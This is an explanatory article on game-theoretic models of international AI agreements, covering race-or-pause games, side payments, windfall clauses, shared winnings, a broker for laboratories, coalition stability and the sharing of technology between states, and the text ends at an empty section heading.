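# Side payments, assistance and other cooperative actions in models of international AI agreements

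## How AI agreements are modelled, and why cooperation is often reduced to restraint

An international AI agreement is an arrangement in which states accept common limits or duties in developing artificial intelligence. Proposals range from shared testing standards to a moratorium on superintelligence, meaning AI that greatly exceeds human ability in nearly all economically valuable work. As of December 2026, the United States and China have agreed to hold a dialogue on AI and set up a channel to warn each other of serious AI incidents, though the channel was not yet operating in mid-November, according to VOA's *US, nine partners sign SI supply chain accord ahead of Trump-Xi meeting* (2026). US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said Presidents Trump and Xi also agreed at a summit in Shenzhen that month that humans must take part in military decisions made with AI, but no written statement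 from the talks contains the agreement, according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*.

No treaty on superintelligence exists to observe, so researchers study models of one. A model specifies the parties, the actions available to each, and the outcome of each combination of choices. States can usually take only a few actions, such as racing, pausing, monitoring each other and punishing. Few models include cooperative actions, in which one party makes another better off. These actions include side payments (money or other value given in return for joining or keeping an agreement) and assistance in kind (technology, computing power, expertise or safety knowledge). When a deal fails in a model without payments, researchers cannot tell from that model whether a payment would have saved it.

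### Four kinds of model

In a formal game, the researcher represents the parties, moves and outcomes with symbols and uses algebra to work out what each party would do. Anyone can check the steps, and the result holds for every value of the symbols. But the algebra becomes unmanageable after a handful of moves, so formal games tend to have two moves. A computer simulation puts similar rules into code and runs them over many rounds, often with many parties that follow fixed rules or copy whoever is doing well. It can handle situations too complicated for algebra, but its results depend on rules the programmer chose.

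In tabletop exercises, people act as governments, companies or AI systems in a scenario, and a facilitator decides the results of their actions. Participants can make offers that the designers never thought of, which is not possible in a model made of equations. But each exercise is a single run with one group, so it is hard to say which results would recur with another. In other simulations, language models, the type of AI behind chatbots, take the place of the participants. Each one gets a written briefing and plays a government or a head of government. Researchers can repeat such a game hundreds of times at little cost, but language models may not choose as governments would, and the wording of the briefing can change their choices.

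### Players, payoffs and the two conditions an agreement must meet

All four use the same few terms. The players are the parties that make choices, here two states. The leader is ahead in AI development, and the follower is behind. A payoff is a number for how good an outcome is for one player. An outcome is stable, or a Nash equilibrium, if neither player can do better by changing only its own choice. Stable outcomes can still be bad. For example, two states can be stuck in a race that both dislike, because neither gains by stopping alone.

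A small example makes the rest concrete. Let p be the chance that a race ends in catastrophe, and q the chance that a given state wins the race if there is no catastrophe. Winning is worth 100, losing is worth nothing, and a catastrophe costs each state 100. A state's payoff from racing is then

(1 − p) · q · 100 − p · 100.

Suppose p is 0.2, and q is 0.7 for the leader and 0.3 for the follower. Racing is then worth 0.8 · 0.7 · 100 − 20 = 36 to the leader and 0.8 · 0.3 · 100 − 20 = 4 to the follower. An agreement removes the risk and gives each state 40, so both sign. These values are illustrative, and nobody has measured them.

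The 36 and the 4 are the outside options, or what each state expects if there is no agreement. The participation condition is that joining be worth at least the outside option, and both states meet it here. The surplus, the parties' total gain over their outside options, is 80 − 40 = 40. The follower gains 36 and the leader gains 4, but a side payment could change this split.

A state that joins an agreement must still decide whether to obey it. The compliance condition is that a member does at least as well by keeping the rules as by cheating. Suppose the leader signs and then races in secret while the follower holds back, raising the leader's chance of winning to 0.9. Cheating is then worth 0.8 · 0.9 · 100 − 20 = 52, against 40 for obeying, so the leader has good reason to break the agreement even though it also has good reason to sign. Measures that make cheating less attractive, such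 as inspections or penalties, can improve compliance, but they do not by themselves give an unwilling state a reason to sign.

A risk belief is a national leader's estimate of how likely racing is to cause a catastrophe and how large the loss would be (0.2 and 100 in the example). It does not include beliefs about whether the other side is cheating. The leader's margin of 4 is thin enough that an agreement could collapse if the leader's chance of winning rose, even if every risk belief stayed the same.

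### A typical formal model: race or pause

*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) is a good example of a formal model of an AI agreement. It responds to a familiar objection to a moratorium on superintelligence, that even if all states would be better off stopping, each has an incentive to carry on because a state that stops while its rival continues falls behind. The paper argues that this incentive depends on the numbers assumed, and that for some numbers stopping is in each state's own interest. It is a preprint and has not been peer reviewed. Two of its authors belong to the Future of Life Institute, which published the October 2025 statement calling for a prohibition on superintelligence.

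The game has two states and one round. Each state either races, which means developing superintelligence with ordinary safety measures, or pauses to maximise safety. If a racing state wins, the chance of catastrophe is 15%, a figure that the authors draw from surveys of AI researchers while granting that such surveys are very uncertain. If a pausing state wins, the chance is zero. Four quantities decide the rest:

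- The capability gap (Δ) is how far the leader is ahead in computing power, research and economic weight. Zero means parity.
- The winner's advantage (W) runs from 0 to 1. A safe win is worth 1 and a safe loss is worth 1 − W, so at W = 1 the loser gets nothing.
- The cost of lost control (C) is how bad an uncontrolled superintelligence would be, measured against a safe win. Both states bear it whoever built the system, and it can exceed 1.
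- Technological uncertainty (σ) governs how firmly the gap decides the winner. Roussel and colleagues describe it as doubt about whether superintelligence is possible at all, but in their formulas one of the two states always wins, so it behaves more like luck in the contest.

Write s for the chance that a state's own win is safe (0.85 if it races, 1 if it pauses) and s′ for the same chance when the rival wins. A state's expected payoff is

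P(win) · [s − (1 − s) · C] + P(lose) · [s′ · (1 − W) − (1 − s′) · C].

The race in the example above is the special case in which the safety of a race is 0.8, W and C are both 1, and both states race. A state that wins with chance 0.7 then gets 0.7 · 0.8 − 0.2 = 0.36, which is the leader's 36 on a scale of 100.

In this model, development continues even when both states pause. One of them still wins, safely, and each state's chance of winning depends on the gap between them. A mutual pause therefore preserves the leader's advantage, whereas the agreement in the running example gives both states the same 40. A state improves its odds by racing while its rival pauses, because safety work slows the rival's development.

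From the payoff formula Roussel and colleagues derive the cost of lost control at which a state switches from racing to pausing. Let L be the state's chance of losing when both make the same choice, s the safety of a race, and B = (1 − s)/σ the boost from racing. If the rival is pausing, a state prefers to pause once

C ≥ W · L · (1 − e^(−B)) / (1 − s) − 1.

If the rival is racing, the bar is higher:

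C ≥ s · W · L · (e^B − 1) / (1 − s) − 1.

Comparing these thresholds for the two states gives four "worlds". In Safe Harmony, C is so high that both states pause. In Trust, a mutual pause and a mutual race are both stable, and the outcome depends on whether each state expects the other to hold back. In Preemption, C is so low that both race, which happens most easily when the states are nearly level. In Subversion, the leader pauses for safety because it is likely to win anyway, while the follower races because it sees a chance to overtake.

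For two evenly matched states, the formulas yield these thresholds under the three settings that Roussel and colleagues plot:

| Setting | Mutual pause is stable from C of about | Mutual pause is the only stable outcome from C of about |
|---|---|---|
| W = 1, σ = 0.1 | 1.6 | 8.9 |
| W = 1, σ = 0.2 | 0.8 | 2.2 |
| W = 0.7, σ = 0.1 | 0.8 | 5.9 |

In the first row, losing control has to be about nine times as bad as winning is good before a state will pause regardless of what its rival does. This ratio is lower when the winner is less certain or the prize for winning is smaller. In this game, states can reach a pause only if they come to see catastrophe as worse or if some other parameter changes, and no state has a move that changes a parameter.

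The clearest example is the winner's advantage, W, which Roussel and colleagues say depends partly on the spill-over benefits that the loser gets from the winner's technology. A leader that promised to share those benefits would in effect lower W, making a pause easier to sustain. The equations therefore capture the effect of sharing, but they don't include sharing as an action, because both states take W as given.

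Roussel and colleagues rest their hopes on C, the perceived cost of lost control, which they argue is rising. They cite the 2023 open letter calling for a six-month pause in training the largest models (over 30,000 signatories), a Reuters/Ipsos poll in which 61% of Americans saw risks to humanity from AI, the declaration by 28 countries at the Bletchley Park summit, and the government safety institutes founded since. This is decent evidence that concern has spread, but weak evidence about C, which in the formulas is how the governments of the two leading states weigh catastrophe against victory. None of it measures C, and the poll covers only Americans. VOA reported that President Trump called the technology "almost completely good" at the Asia-Pacific summit in Shenzhen in November 2026, though he added that it needed watching.

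### The RAND game

*A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* (Abraham, Kavner and Moon, 2025), a study for the American research organisation RAND, uses a simpler game. Two identical countries each choose a baseline or an accelerated path to artificial general intelligence (AGI), which the study defines as AI that can substitute for human thinking on most or all tasks of economic and military relevance. The first country to reach AGI receives a payoff of A and the other receives B. If both take the same path, each has an even chance of being first. If only one accelerates, the other's chance falls below one half, to x. If either country accelerates, both countries' payoffs fall by c.

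Accelerating alone thus brings an expected gain of (0.5 − x)(A − B). With A = 100, B = 20 and x = 0.3, for example, the gain is 16. If c is below 16, the game is a prisoner's dilemma, in which each country accelerates whatever the other does and both end up worse off than if neither had. If c is above 16, it is a coordination game, in which mutual caution and mutual acceleration are both stable.

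Mutual acceleration remains stable however large c grows, because a country whose rival is accelerating incurs c whether or not it holds back, and holding back would only forfeit its chance of winning. In the game of Roussel and colleagues, by contrast, the danger comes from whichever state wins, so a state that fears catastrophe enough will pause alone. Which assumption is closer to the truth depends on whether a careful winner can still prevent the harm a careless rival might do, and neither paper settles that.

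Abraham and colleagues also model a game with many rounds, in which AGI arrives at an unknown time and AI brings smaller returns until then. Both countries can remain cautious if each threatens to accelerate permanently once the other does. The threat works best when AGI is unlikely to arrive in any given round and sustained mutual caution brings higher returns than mutual acceleration before AGI arrives. In this longer game too, the only thing one country can do to the other is withdraw its restraint.

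The RAND game has no transfers between countries. The second country receives a payoff B from adopting AGI after the first has built it, but the first country does not decide the size of B. Abraham and colleagues list eleven ways to extend their work, including unequal payoffs, more players and differing perceptions of risk. They do not list payments between countries, although they mention earlier research by Han and colleagues (2021) on rewards and sanctions between competitors.

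### Why restraint is all that is left

Models of AI agreements reduce cooperation to restraint partly because they inherit the structure of earlier models. Abraham and colleagues build on Cold War studies of arms races, in which each side chooses whether to arm and cooperation means not arming. A game about AI based on those studies starts with two moves, go and stop. They note in their survey of that literature that rivals often escape the trap of an arms race when they gain more options, yet their game has only the usual two.

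Modellers also reduce cooperation to restraint to keep their models simple, which is reasonable because every added move multiplies the cases to work through. Roussel and colleagues allow two moves, pausing and racing, and defend this choice on the ground that governments in fact do one or the other. The third move they consider is putting more effort into safety while development continues, which is still a state's decision about its own programme. None of the seven extensions they propose involves one state offering anything to another.

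The omission also matters less in RAND's model than it might seem, because the two countries are identical. They gain equally from mutual caution, so neither needs compensation for joining. A promise to reward the other for obeying could still matter, but a payment would have no imbalance to correct. Real rivals differ from each other, as do the states in the game of Roussel and colleagues.

In their Subversion world, suppose W = 1, σ = 0.1, the gap is 0.2 and the penalty for losing control is 2. If both states pause, the follower has a 12% chance of winning. If it races while the leader pauses, its chance rises to 38% and its payoff rises from 0.12 to 0.21, even after accounting for the risk of catastrophe. The leader's payoff falls from 0.88 to 0.51.

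The follower races because it knows the leader has paused, so better monitoring would not help. The follower is not mistaken about the danger either, since both states set the harm from lost control at 2. The follower gains 0.09 by racing and the leader loses 0.37, about four times as much, but the game has no move that lets the leader pay the follower to stop.

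## Side payments: when a transfer makes an agreement possible

A side payment can make an agreement possible when one state would lose by joining and another would gain more than that loss. Jackson and Wilkie (2000), in *Endogenous Games and Mechanisms*, give the general rule, which goes back to the economist Ronald Coase. If one party loses y from restraint and another gains x, where x is larger than y, any payment between y and x from the second party to the first gives both a reason to agree.

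### The range of workable payments

In the running example, the agreement gives each state 40 and the leader had a 0.7 chance of winning a race. Raise that chance to 0.8 and keep the chance of catastrophe, p, at 0.2. Racing is then worth

leader: 0.8 · 0.8 · 100 − 20 = 44

follower: 0.8 · 0.2 · 100 − 20 = −4.

The leader now refuses, because 40 is less than 44. Neither side has changed its mind about the danger. The follower still badly wants the agreement, which would make it 44 better off.

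Let T be a payment from the follower to the leader. The leader is willing to join if 40 + T ≥ 44 and the follower if 40 − T ≥ −4, so any T from 4 to 44 makes both willing. A follower that paid 44 would end up at −4, the same as in a race, but it gets only 40 from the agreement and would have to find the other 4 elsewhere.

The range is as wide as the surplus, which is 80 − (44 − 4) = 40. Without a surplus, no payment works. If both national leaders put the chance of catastrophe at p, racing is worth 100 − 300p to the two states together, while the agreement is worth 80. When p is below about 0.067, racing is worth more in total, and the follower cannot pay the leading state enough to make it agree.

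Within the range, the price depends on bargaining. A follower that can make one final offer pays 4, and a leader that can do so collects 44. An equal split of the surplus gives each state 20 more than it would get from racing, which takes a payment of 24 and leaves the leader with 64 and the follower with 16. This split is equal in gains and very unequal in totals, because the leader starts from a much better outside option. For a leader with chance q of winning, the equal-split payment is

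T = 50 · (1 − p) · (2q − 1),

so the price rises with the leader's advantage and falls as the race becomes more dangerous.

The leader can also pay the follower. If the game of Roussel and colleagues allowed transfers, the leader in their Subversion case could pay the follower to pause. Any payment from 0.09 (the follower's gain from racing) to 0.37 (the leader's loss) would leave both at least as well off.

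### The exchange rate between payment and risk belief

A national leader who sees more danger in racing needs less money to sign. With q at 0.8, racing is worth 80 − 180p to the leader, so the smallest payment it accepts is 40 − 180p:

| Leader's estimate of p | Value of racing to the leader | Smallest payment it accepts |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 80 | 40 |
| 0.1 | 62 | 22 |
| 0.2 | 44 | 4 |
| 0.222 | 40 | 0 |

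Each percentage point added to the leader's estimate of the chance of catastrophe has the same effect on its willingness to sign as a payment of 1.8 units. Convincing the leader that the chance is just above 0.222 instead of 0.2 would therefore have the same effect as paying it 4 units.

Payments also make the follower's risk belief matter. Without them, the follower signs at any p, so the deal depends on the leader's estimate alone. With them, a more worried follower will pay more, up to 20 + 120p by its own estimate. Some payment is acceptable to both whenever

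9 · p(leader) + 6 · p(follower) ≥ 1.

A leader that saw no danger would sign in return for a payment of 40, and a follower that estimated p at 0.2 would pay up to 44. So a worried follower can pay an unworried leader to show restraint.

Payment and persuasion are only partial substitutes, however. Persuasion gives the leader its own reasons to want the race to stop. A paid leader may not have changed its mind, so a missed payment can end its cooperation. But a follower can decide to pay, while it cannot decide what the leader believes. Under the formulas of Roussel and colleagues, the follower in the Subversion case would pause without being paid only if C, the cost of lost control, rose from 2 to about 3.6. With C at 2, a payment of 0.09 would also make it pause.

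### Compensation, shares of winnings and bribes

Compensation covers what a party loses by joining. In the example, the leader loses 4, so anything it receives above 4 is a share of the surplus. The distinction matters in negotiations because a state can defend a claim for compensation by pointing to its loss, but has only bargaining power to support a claim on the surplus. When q is 0.7, the leader gains by signing, so it is owed no compensation, though it may still ask for money.

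A share of future winnings is a promise that whoever builds the technology will give others part of the gains. The amount owed grows with the gains, and nobody pays anything now, so a state with little cash can make the promise as easily as a rich one. But payment is due only after one party has won, and by then that party may be too powerful for anyone to make it pay.

A bribe goes to the people who decide, not to the state that bears the loss. The follower might get a signature by privately giving the leader's head of government something worth far less than 4, but that state would still lose 4 by signing. A later government would have good reason to withdraw. Models that assign one payoff to each state cannot represent the difference between compensation and a bribe, because they treat the state and its head of government as the same player.

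### The windfall clause

The first detailed proposal for sharing the gains from AI applied to companies. In 2020 Cullen O'Keefe and colleagues proposed a windfall clause, under which AI developers would promise in advance to donate a large part of any extreme profits to good causes. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (Bova, Müller and Harack, 2021) added this promise to a well-known model of an AI race by Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman.

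In that model, each firm chooses a level of safety between 0 and 1, and more safety slows it down. The firm with the highest capability minus safety wins, and the winner's safety level is the probability of avoiding a disaster. Enmity, e, measures how bad a rival's victory is compared with a disaster, so at e = 0.5 a rival's victory is half as bad. When firms know each other's capabilities and the most capable firm leads the next by Δ, the winner chooses a safety level of Δ/e, up to a maximum of 1. The race is therefore more dangerous when the lead is small or enmity is strong.

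The clause has two settings. The pledge, τ, is the share of the winnings that the winner gives away. Donation enmity, d, measures how bad it is, compared with a disaster, for the money to go to the chosen causes. Bova and colleagues show that the clause reduces effective enmity from e to

e · (1 − τ) / (1 − τd),

and the value of the prize to 1 − τd.

For example, when e = 0.5, Δ = 0.2 and d = 0.4, the winner's safety and expected payoff are both 0.4 without a clause. A pledge of about 71% of the winnings raises safety to 1. The winner gives most of the prize away, but its payoff still rises to about 0.71 because it no longer faces a 60% chance of disaster. The loser's payoff rises from 0.2 to about 0.57.

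Bova and colleagues find such gains in a wide range of cases, and the largest when competition is most dangerous. With two firms, e = 0.5 and moderate difficulty, firms that don't yet know who is ahead gain by pledging the whole prize if d is at most 0.4. Firms that later learn their positions usually still prefer the clause to no clause, though the likely winner would like to weaken it.

These gains depend on how strongly enmity affects safety in the model, and nobody has measured that effect in real firms. Bova and colleagues also assume that firms keep their promises, though they acknowledge that a winner might be able to disrupt legal proceedings against it. The donations go to good causes, so the clause makes losing less bad but doesn't pay any rival to hold back.

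### Sharing the prize between states

Tan (2025), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, applies the same idea to two states racing to deploy AGI, and treats the windfall clause as a treaty mechanism. The winner's payment now goes to the rival. Let V be the value of AGI, I the cost of deploying it, π the chance that deployment is safe, D the cost of a disaster to each state, and S the share of the value that goes to the state that comes second. The payoffs are

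first to deploy: (1 − S)πV − (1 − π)D − I

second: SπV − (1 − π)D.

A state rushes once being first is worth more than being second. Setting the two payoffs equal gives the value of AGI at which that happens:

V = I / ((1 − 2S)π).

The threshold is I/π when S = 0, twice as high when S = 0.25, and five times as high when S = 0.4. When S = 0.5, there is no reason to be first at any value.

D does not appear in the threshold. Both states suffer the disaster whoever causes it, so the term is the same on both sides and cancels out. States may therefore rush when AGI is valuable enough to make being first better than being second, but not valuable enough to make deployment worthwhile given the risk. Tan calls this band of values the "suicide region". With illustrative numbers (I = 10, π = 0.8 and D = 100), the band looks like this:

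| Second state's share, S | States rush once V exceeds | Deploying is worth the risk to the first state once V exceeds |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12.5 | 37.5 |
| 0.1 | 15.6 | 41.7 |
| 0.25 | 25 | 50 |
| 0.4 | 62.5 | 62.5 |

A quarter share doubles the threshold for rushing but leaves the band as wide as before, because the first state also keeps less of the prize. The band disappears only at S = 0.4. Tan gives a general formula for this critical share, (1 − π)D / (I + 2(1 − π)D), which approaches one half as disaster becomes worse. So to make states wait for a safe moment, the prize would have to be split almost equally.

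Tan's result differs from the running example, in which a little more fear makes the leader sign, because holding back has different consequences in the two models. In the running example, a state that holds back gets an agreement that removes the danger, whereas in Tan's game its rival deploys instead and the danger stays. Persuading a national leader that catastrophe would be terrible helps only if a deal on offer would prevent it. The estimate of π, which is one part of a risk belief, still matters in Tan's game. A lower estimate raises the threshold, and halving π has the same effect on the threshold as a quarter share.

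Fear of disaster can also make a state more eager to deploy first. If the state thinks its own system is safer than its rival's, D no longer cancels, and a larger D strengthens its incentive to rush. With no sharing, a state that puts its own π at 0.8 and its rival's at 0.75 would rush at a value of 6.25 instead of 12.5. If it thought disaster was twice as bad, it would deploy at any value above zero. An equal share would not fully remove this incentive, because the state would still want to keep a less careful rival from deploying.

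The two states in Tan's main model are identical, so each expects to receive the share as often as it gives it up. This makes a sharing rule look like a smaller sacrifice than it would be for a real leader. In the running example, a rule requiring the winner of a race to give the loser a quarter of the prize would cut the value of racing for the leader from 44 to 32. The leader would then prefer the agreement, but it would have no reason to accept the sharing rule. Bova and colleagues avoid this problem because sharing in their model also makes the race safer, which benefits the leader. Where sharing has no such effect, the leader needs something in return for accepting the rule.

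### A broker between laboratories

Kapelko (2026), in *A Pigouvian Matchmaker Mechanism for De-escalating the AGI Race*, applies Tan's thresholds to AI laboratories instead of states. Kapelko objects that liability rules and windfall clauses need an authority to enforce them, and that none exists above states. Kapelko instead proposes a voluntary broker that helps laboratories trade computing power, data and research results, charges a fee on each deal, and spends the money on alignment research, which aims to make AI systems pursue the goals their developers intend.

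The deals must leave the laboratories better off. Suppose two laboratories are worth 100 each and could each gain 10% by cooperating, for a joint gain of 20. They won't arrange the deal themselves if searching, contracts and checking would cost 25. If the broker charges 6 in total, each laboratory gains 7. Kapelko assumes that direct deals are currently too costly, and the mechanism depends on this assumption.

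Such deals also speed up the race, so Kapelko sets the fee using the economist Arthur Pigou's principle of charging people for the harm they cause to others. The fee equals the extra damage expected because the deal leaves less time for safety research. As the fund grows, π rises, and deployment becomes worth its risk at a lower value of AGI. Kapelko proves that, under certain conditions, the suicide region closes in finite time.

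One of these conditions is that S be greater than zero. With the numbers in the table above and a share of 0.25, safety has to reach 95% before the region closes. With a share of 0.05 it has to reach about 99.4%, and with no share the region never closes. The broker therefore works best alongside the sharing of winnings and cannot fully replace it. The higher safety also lowers the threshold for rushing, since I/((1 − 2S)π) falls as π rises, so the laboratories have no more reason to wait even though the race is safer.

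The research must also not speed up AI development. Kapelko shows that if too much of it does, arranging more deals cannot make the scheme work, and only reducing this leakage can. In a stricter version of the calculation, even a little leakage becomes harmful once the broker arranges enough deals.

Kapelko's paper treats states only as an open problem. Government programmes could bypass the broker, although Kapelko expects little direct cooperation between the American and Chinese programmes anyway, because of export controls and other restrictions. The mechanism is thus a way to fund safety from the gains of cooperation between companies, and it does little to show what one state would have to pay another to stop.

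### When each side hides what the deal is worth

The range from 4 to 44 assumes that both states know each other's payoffs. In practice a government may not know how dangerous its rival thinks racing is, and the rival has reason to mislead it.

Suppose the follower thinks it equally likely that the leader estimates p at 0.2 and would sign for 4, or estimates p at 0.05 and would sign for 31. The follower's own estimate is still 0.2, and it would pay up to 44. An offer of 31 always succeeds and gains the follower 13. An offer of 4 succeeds half the time and gains it 40 when it does, or 20 on average. The follower therefore offers 4, and half the time the agreement fails even though both sides could have gained from one. A leader that would accept 4 also has an incentive to claim that it needs 31.

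A treaty could fix the price in advance at, say, 35, and both kinds of leader would sign. But the most the follower would pay may also be hidden. A follower that put p at 0.05 would pay at most 26, and no single price would then suit every pair of states that could gain from a deal.

In 1983, Roger Myerson and Mark Satterthwaite considered a buyer and a seller who each privately know what an object is worth to them, where either might value it more. They proved that no bargaining procedure can complete every worthwhile sale if both sides join freely, have no reason to lie and receive no money from outside. The proof assumes that the two values are independent and can fall anywhere within their ranges. A leader that sells its restraint to a follower is in much the same position as the seller.

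The condition about outside money suggests that countries outside the race, which would also suffer from a catastrophe, could add to the payment so that more deals go through. Better information about the other side's capabilities and intentions would also help, though states guard this information. Bova and colleagues leave out the case in which firms choose a windfall clause while hiding their capabilities, because a firm's pledge would then reveal how strong it thinks it is.

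### When promises distort the game

Even perfect information does not guarantee that side payments lead to a good outcome. Jackson and Wilkie study games in which, before choosing their actions, the players may make any binding promises to pay each other depending on what each of them does. One of their examples is a prisoner's dilemma in which two players can each contribute to something that benefits both. In an AI agreement, contributing would mean pausing. The first number in each cell is A's payoff and the second is B's:

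| | B contributes | B does not |
|---|---|---|
| A contributes | 2, 2 | −1, 4 |
| A does not | 4, −1 | 0, 0 |

Without promises, neither contributes. The obvious solution is for each to promise the other slightly more than 2, say 2.1, for contributing. Both then contribute, the payments cancel out, and each ends with 2.

But A can do better by changing its promises. It offers B only 1.1 for contributing, and also promises to pay B 10 if A itself contributes. A makes the second promise so that it would lose heavily by contributing, and B therefore knows A won't do it. B then does best by contributing for the 1.1. A ends with 2.9 and B with 0.1, and their total falls from 4 to 3. The equivalent in an AI race would be a state that commits itself to keep racing and then pays its rival just enough to pause.

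Jackson and Wilkie conclude that players use promises to change the game to their own advantage, which only sometimes serves the common good. The journal version, *Endogenous games and mechanisms* (2005), still finds that payments need not lead to an efficient outcome, even when contracts cost nothing and players are fully informed. Payments do lead to efficient outcomes in some games, including some with a shared resource. *Alternate contracts for side payments* reports that two players who take turns making promises can reach some efficient outcomes that simultaneous promises would undo.

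An AI treaty should settle which payments each party may promise. Jackson and Wilkie suggest that where unrestricted promises fail, limits on allowable contracts should emerge, or a third party with power to rule on them. No court can enforce a debt between great powers, so states would face this problem as well as doubt about whether anyone will pay at all.

### When more than two states are involved

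A state can leave an agreement among many states and still enjoy the safety that the others provide, whereas leaving a two-state agreement ends it. Economists have studied this free riding mainly in environmental treaties. Carraro and Siniscalco (1997), in *International Environmental Agreements*, distinguish a profitable coalition, in which each member does better than if nobody cooperated, from a stable one, in which no member gains by leaving and no outsider gains by joining.

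An example with ten identical states shows the difference. Pausing costs a state 5 and gives every state, including the one that pauses, a benefit of 2. Coalition members jointly choose whatever is best for the group. A coalition of two would not pause, because each member would receive 4 at a cost of 5. A coalition of three would pause, and each member would gain 1. If one of the three left, the other two would stop pausing, so nobody leaves. But a fourth state would get 8 − 5 = 3 by joining and already gets 6 by staying out. The coalition therefore stays at three, although each of the ten states would gain 15 if they all joined.

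The fourth state would lose 3 by joining, so the three members can bring it in by paying it 1 each. Each of the three then receives 8, loses 5 by pausing and pays 1 to the newcomer, for a gain of 2 instead of 1. But the larger coalition also gives each of them a reason to leave, because a state that left would collect 6 if the remaining three carried on.

Carraro and Siniscalco introduced this line of argument in *Strategies for the international protection of the environment* (1993). They show that countries can finance such transfers from their own gains and so win more signatories, possibly including every country. But the expansion requires some form of commitment by countries that would otherwise leave. According to their later survey, this requirement is weaker when countries differ. In *Beyond Kyoto*, a later paper on climate negotiations, Carraro concludes that an agreement signed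 by all countries is quite unlikely even with suitable transfers.

Treaty design can supply some of this commitment. If an agreement lapses whenever any member leaves, a departing state can no longer free-ride on the rest, and any coalition that is profitable is also stable. Bova and colleagues similarly let the windfall clause take effect only after every competitor has signed. But one state can then block the whole agreement by holding out, which puts it in a strong position to demand money.

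### Paying those who threaten to race

One objection to side payments is that they reward states for threatening to race. In the running example, if the leader raises its chance of winning from 0.8 to 0.9 before talks begin, the smallest payment it will accept rises from 4 to 12 and the equal-split payment from 24 to 32. As long as the extra capability costs less than 8, the leader profits from building it even if it never intends to use it. Other states may conclude that starting a programme is the way to get paid.

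One reply is that it is worth paying a state to drop a threat only if the state would gain by carrying it out. With q at 0.7, the leader would get 36 from racing and 40 from the agreement, so it should sign even if the follower refuses to pay. This works when the follower knows the leader's payoffs. A follower that cannot tell whether the leader would get 36 or 44 from racing may pay a leader that would have signed anyway, or refuse to pay one that would otherwise race.

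Negotiators could also base the payment on each state's capability at an earlier date, so that a state gains nothing by building up before the talks. The leader that went from 0.8 to 0.9 would still receive 24. It would end with 64, more than the 52 it now expects from racing, so it would sign. But if the treaty had granted it only the bare compensation of 4, it would end with 44 and refuse to sign. A fixed date therefore deters a build-up only if the payment leaves the state with comfortably more than it would expect from racing.

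States might also make the race more dangerous to get better terms. Whether this works depends on who sets the payment. If p rises from 0.2 to 0.3 for both, the equal-split payment falls from 24 to 21, but a leader able to set the payment could demand 56 instead of 44. Bova and colleagues find that firms are more willing to join a windfall clause when the competition is more dangerous, but they advise policymakers not to raise the danger on purpose. If the danger were raised and the deal then fell through, everyone would be in a more dangerous race than before.

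Sharing winnings removes part of the incentive to threaten, because the money depends on who wins and not on who threatens. A windfall clause that pays good causes goes further, since no rival receives anything. But the payment of 4 was meant to compensate a leader that would lose by stopping, and neither scheme gives that leader cash today. A follower that refuses on principle to pay the 4 ends up with −4 instead of 36. Refusing makes sense only if paying this leader would lead others to make demands that reduce the follower's payoff by more than 40 in total.

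## Assistance in kind: sharing technology, computing power and safety knowledge

A state can also bring another into an agreement by giving it technology, computing power or expertise. In the running example, a cash payment of 4 changes what the agreement is worth to each state by moving 4 from one to the other, but it doesn't change the danger of a race or either side's odds of winning. Technology can change those odds, make either side's systems safer, and let each side see more of what the other is doing, so assistance often changes what racing is worth.

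### Four kinds of assistance

Access to finished models lets the recipient use a system, usually over the internet, without learning how to build it. Computing power means chips, or time on chips that someone else hosts. Capability knowledge covers how to make AI more powerful, such as training methods and algorithms. Safety knowledge covers how to test, monitor and contain AI systems, including which mistakes to avoid.

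| Kind | Main effect in a model | Can the giver take it back? | What can the parties check? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Access to finished models | Makes the agreement worth more to the recipient | Yes, by cutting off access | The provider can see how the recipient uses the model |
| Computing power | Raises the recipient's chance of winning a race | Yes, if the giver hosts the chips | The number and location of chips, and their use if both sides accept monitoring |
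| Capability knowledge | Raises the recipient's chance of winning a race | No | That something arrived, but not whether the giver kept the best part |
| Safety knowledge | Lowers the chance of catastrophe | No | Whether the recipient applies it, if auditors can visit |

These kinds of assistance overlap in practice. A recipient with access to a finished model can train its own models on its answers, and a model that programs well can speed up AI research. The same chips can run a hospital's software or train a military system. In August 2025 the Trump administration allowed Nvidia and AMD to sell advanced AI chips to China in exchange for 15% of the revenue. Fortune (2025) observed that this turned export controls into something like a bargaining tool.

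Economists face the same overlap outside AI. Camacho, Garfinkel and colleagues (2025) model a developed country that can transfer dual-use technology, which has both civilian and military uses, to a developing one. Both countries can spend their resources on arms or on ordinary goods, so a transfer affects them both directly and through those spending choices. A model that counted only the recipient's economic gain would leave out much of what worries the giver.

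### Why the leader may refuse to help

Suppose the leader gives the follower computing power or capability knowledge that lowers the leader's own chance of winning, q, from 0.8 to 0.7. The chance of catastrophe, p, stays at 0.2. Racing is now worth

leader: 0.8 · 0.7 · 100 − 20 = 36

follower: 0.8 · 0.3 · 100 − 20 = 4.

Before the aid, these figures were 44 and −4. The agreement still gives each state 40, so the leader no longer gains by leaving it.

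The leader may still refuse to give the aid, because it gets 44 if it keeps its technology and races but 40 if it helps the follower and signs. The aid removes the temptation to leave the agreement only by making the leader weaker, so a leader that foresees this has no reason to give it. It would need at least 4 in return, the same as the smallest cash payment it would have accepted without any aid.

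The order of events also matters. If the leader hands over the technology and the follower then backs out, the leader is left with 36. Even if the follower stays, the leader has lost bargaining power. Before the aid, an equal split of the surplus would have required the follower to pay 24. Afterwards it requires only 16, so the leader would end with 56 instead of 64.

Aid makes more sense for a leader that already wants to sign. When its chance of winning, q, is 0.7, the leader gains 4 by joining. The follower may still worry that q will rise to 0.8 under the agreement and that the leader will then leave. If the leader promises to share enough to hold q at 0.7, it gives up only an advantage it did not have when it signed. The follower then needs some way to make the leader keep that promise.

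Aid that narrows the gap between leader and follower can also make a later race more dangerous. In the race model that Bova and colleagues use, halving a small lead also halves the winner's safety. In *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023) also study states that must trade safety against performance, and find that races are usually more dangerous when a small lead in performance greatly improves the chance of victory. In such a race, bringing the follower nearly level could make an agreement easier to keep but make its collapse worse.

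### When safety knowledge helps the giver

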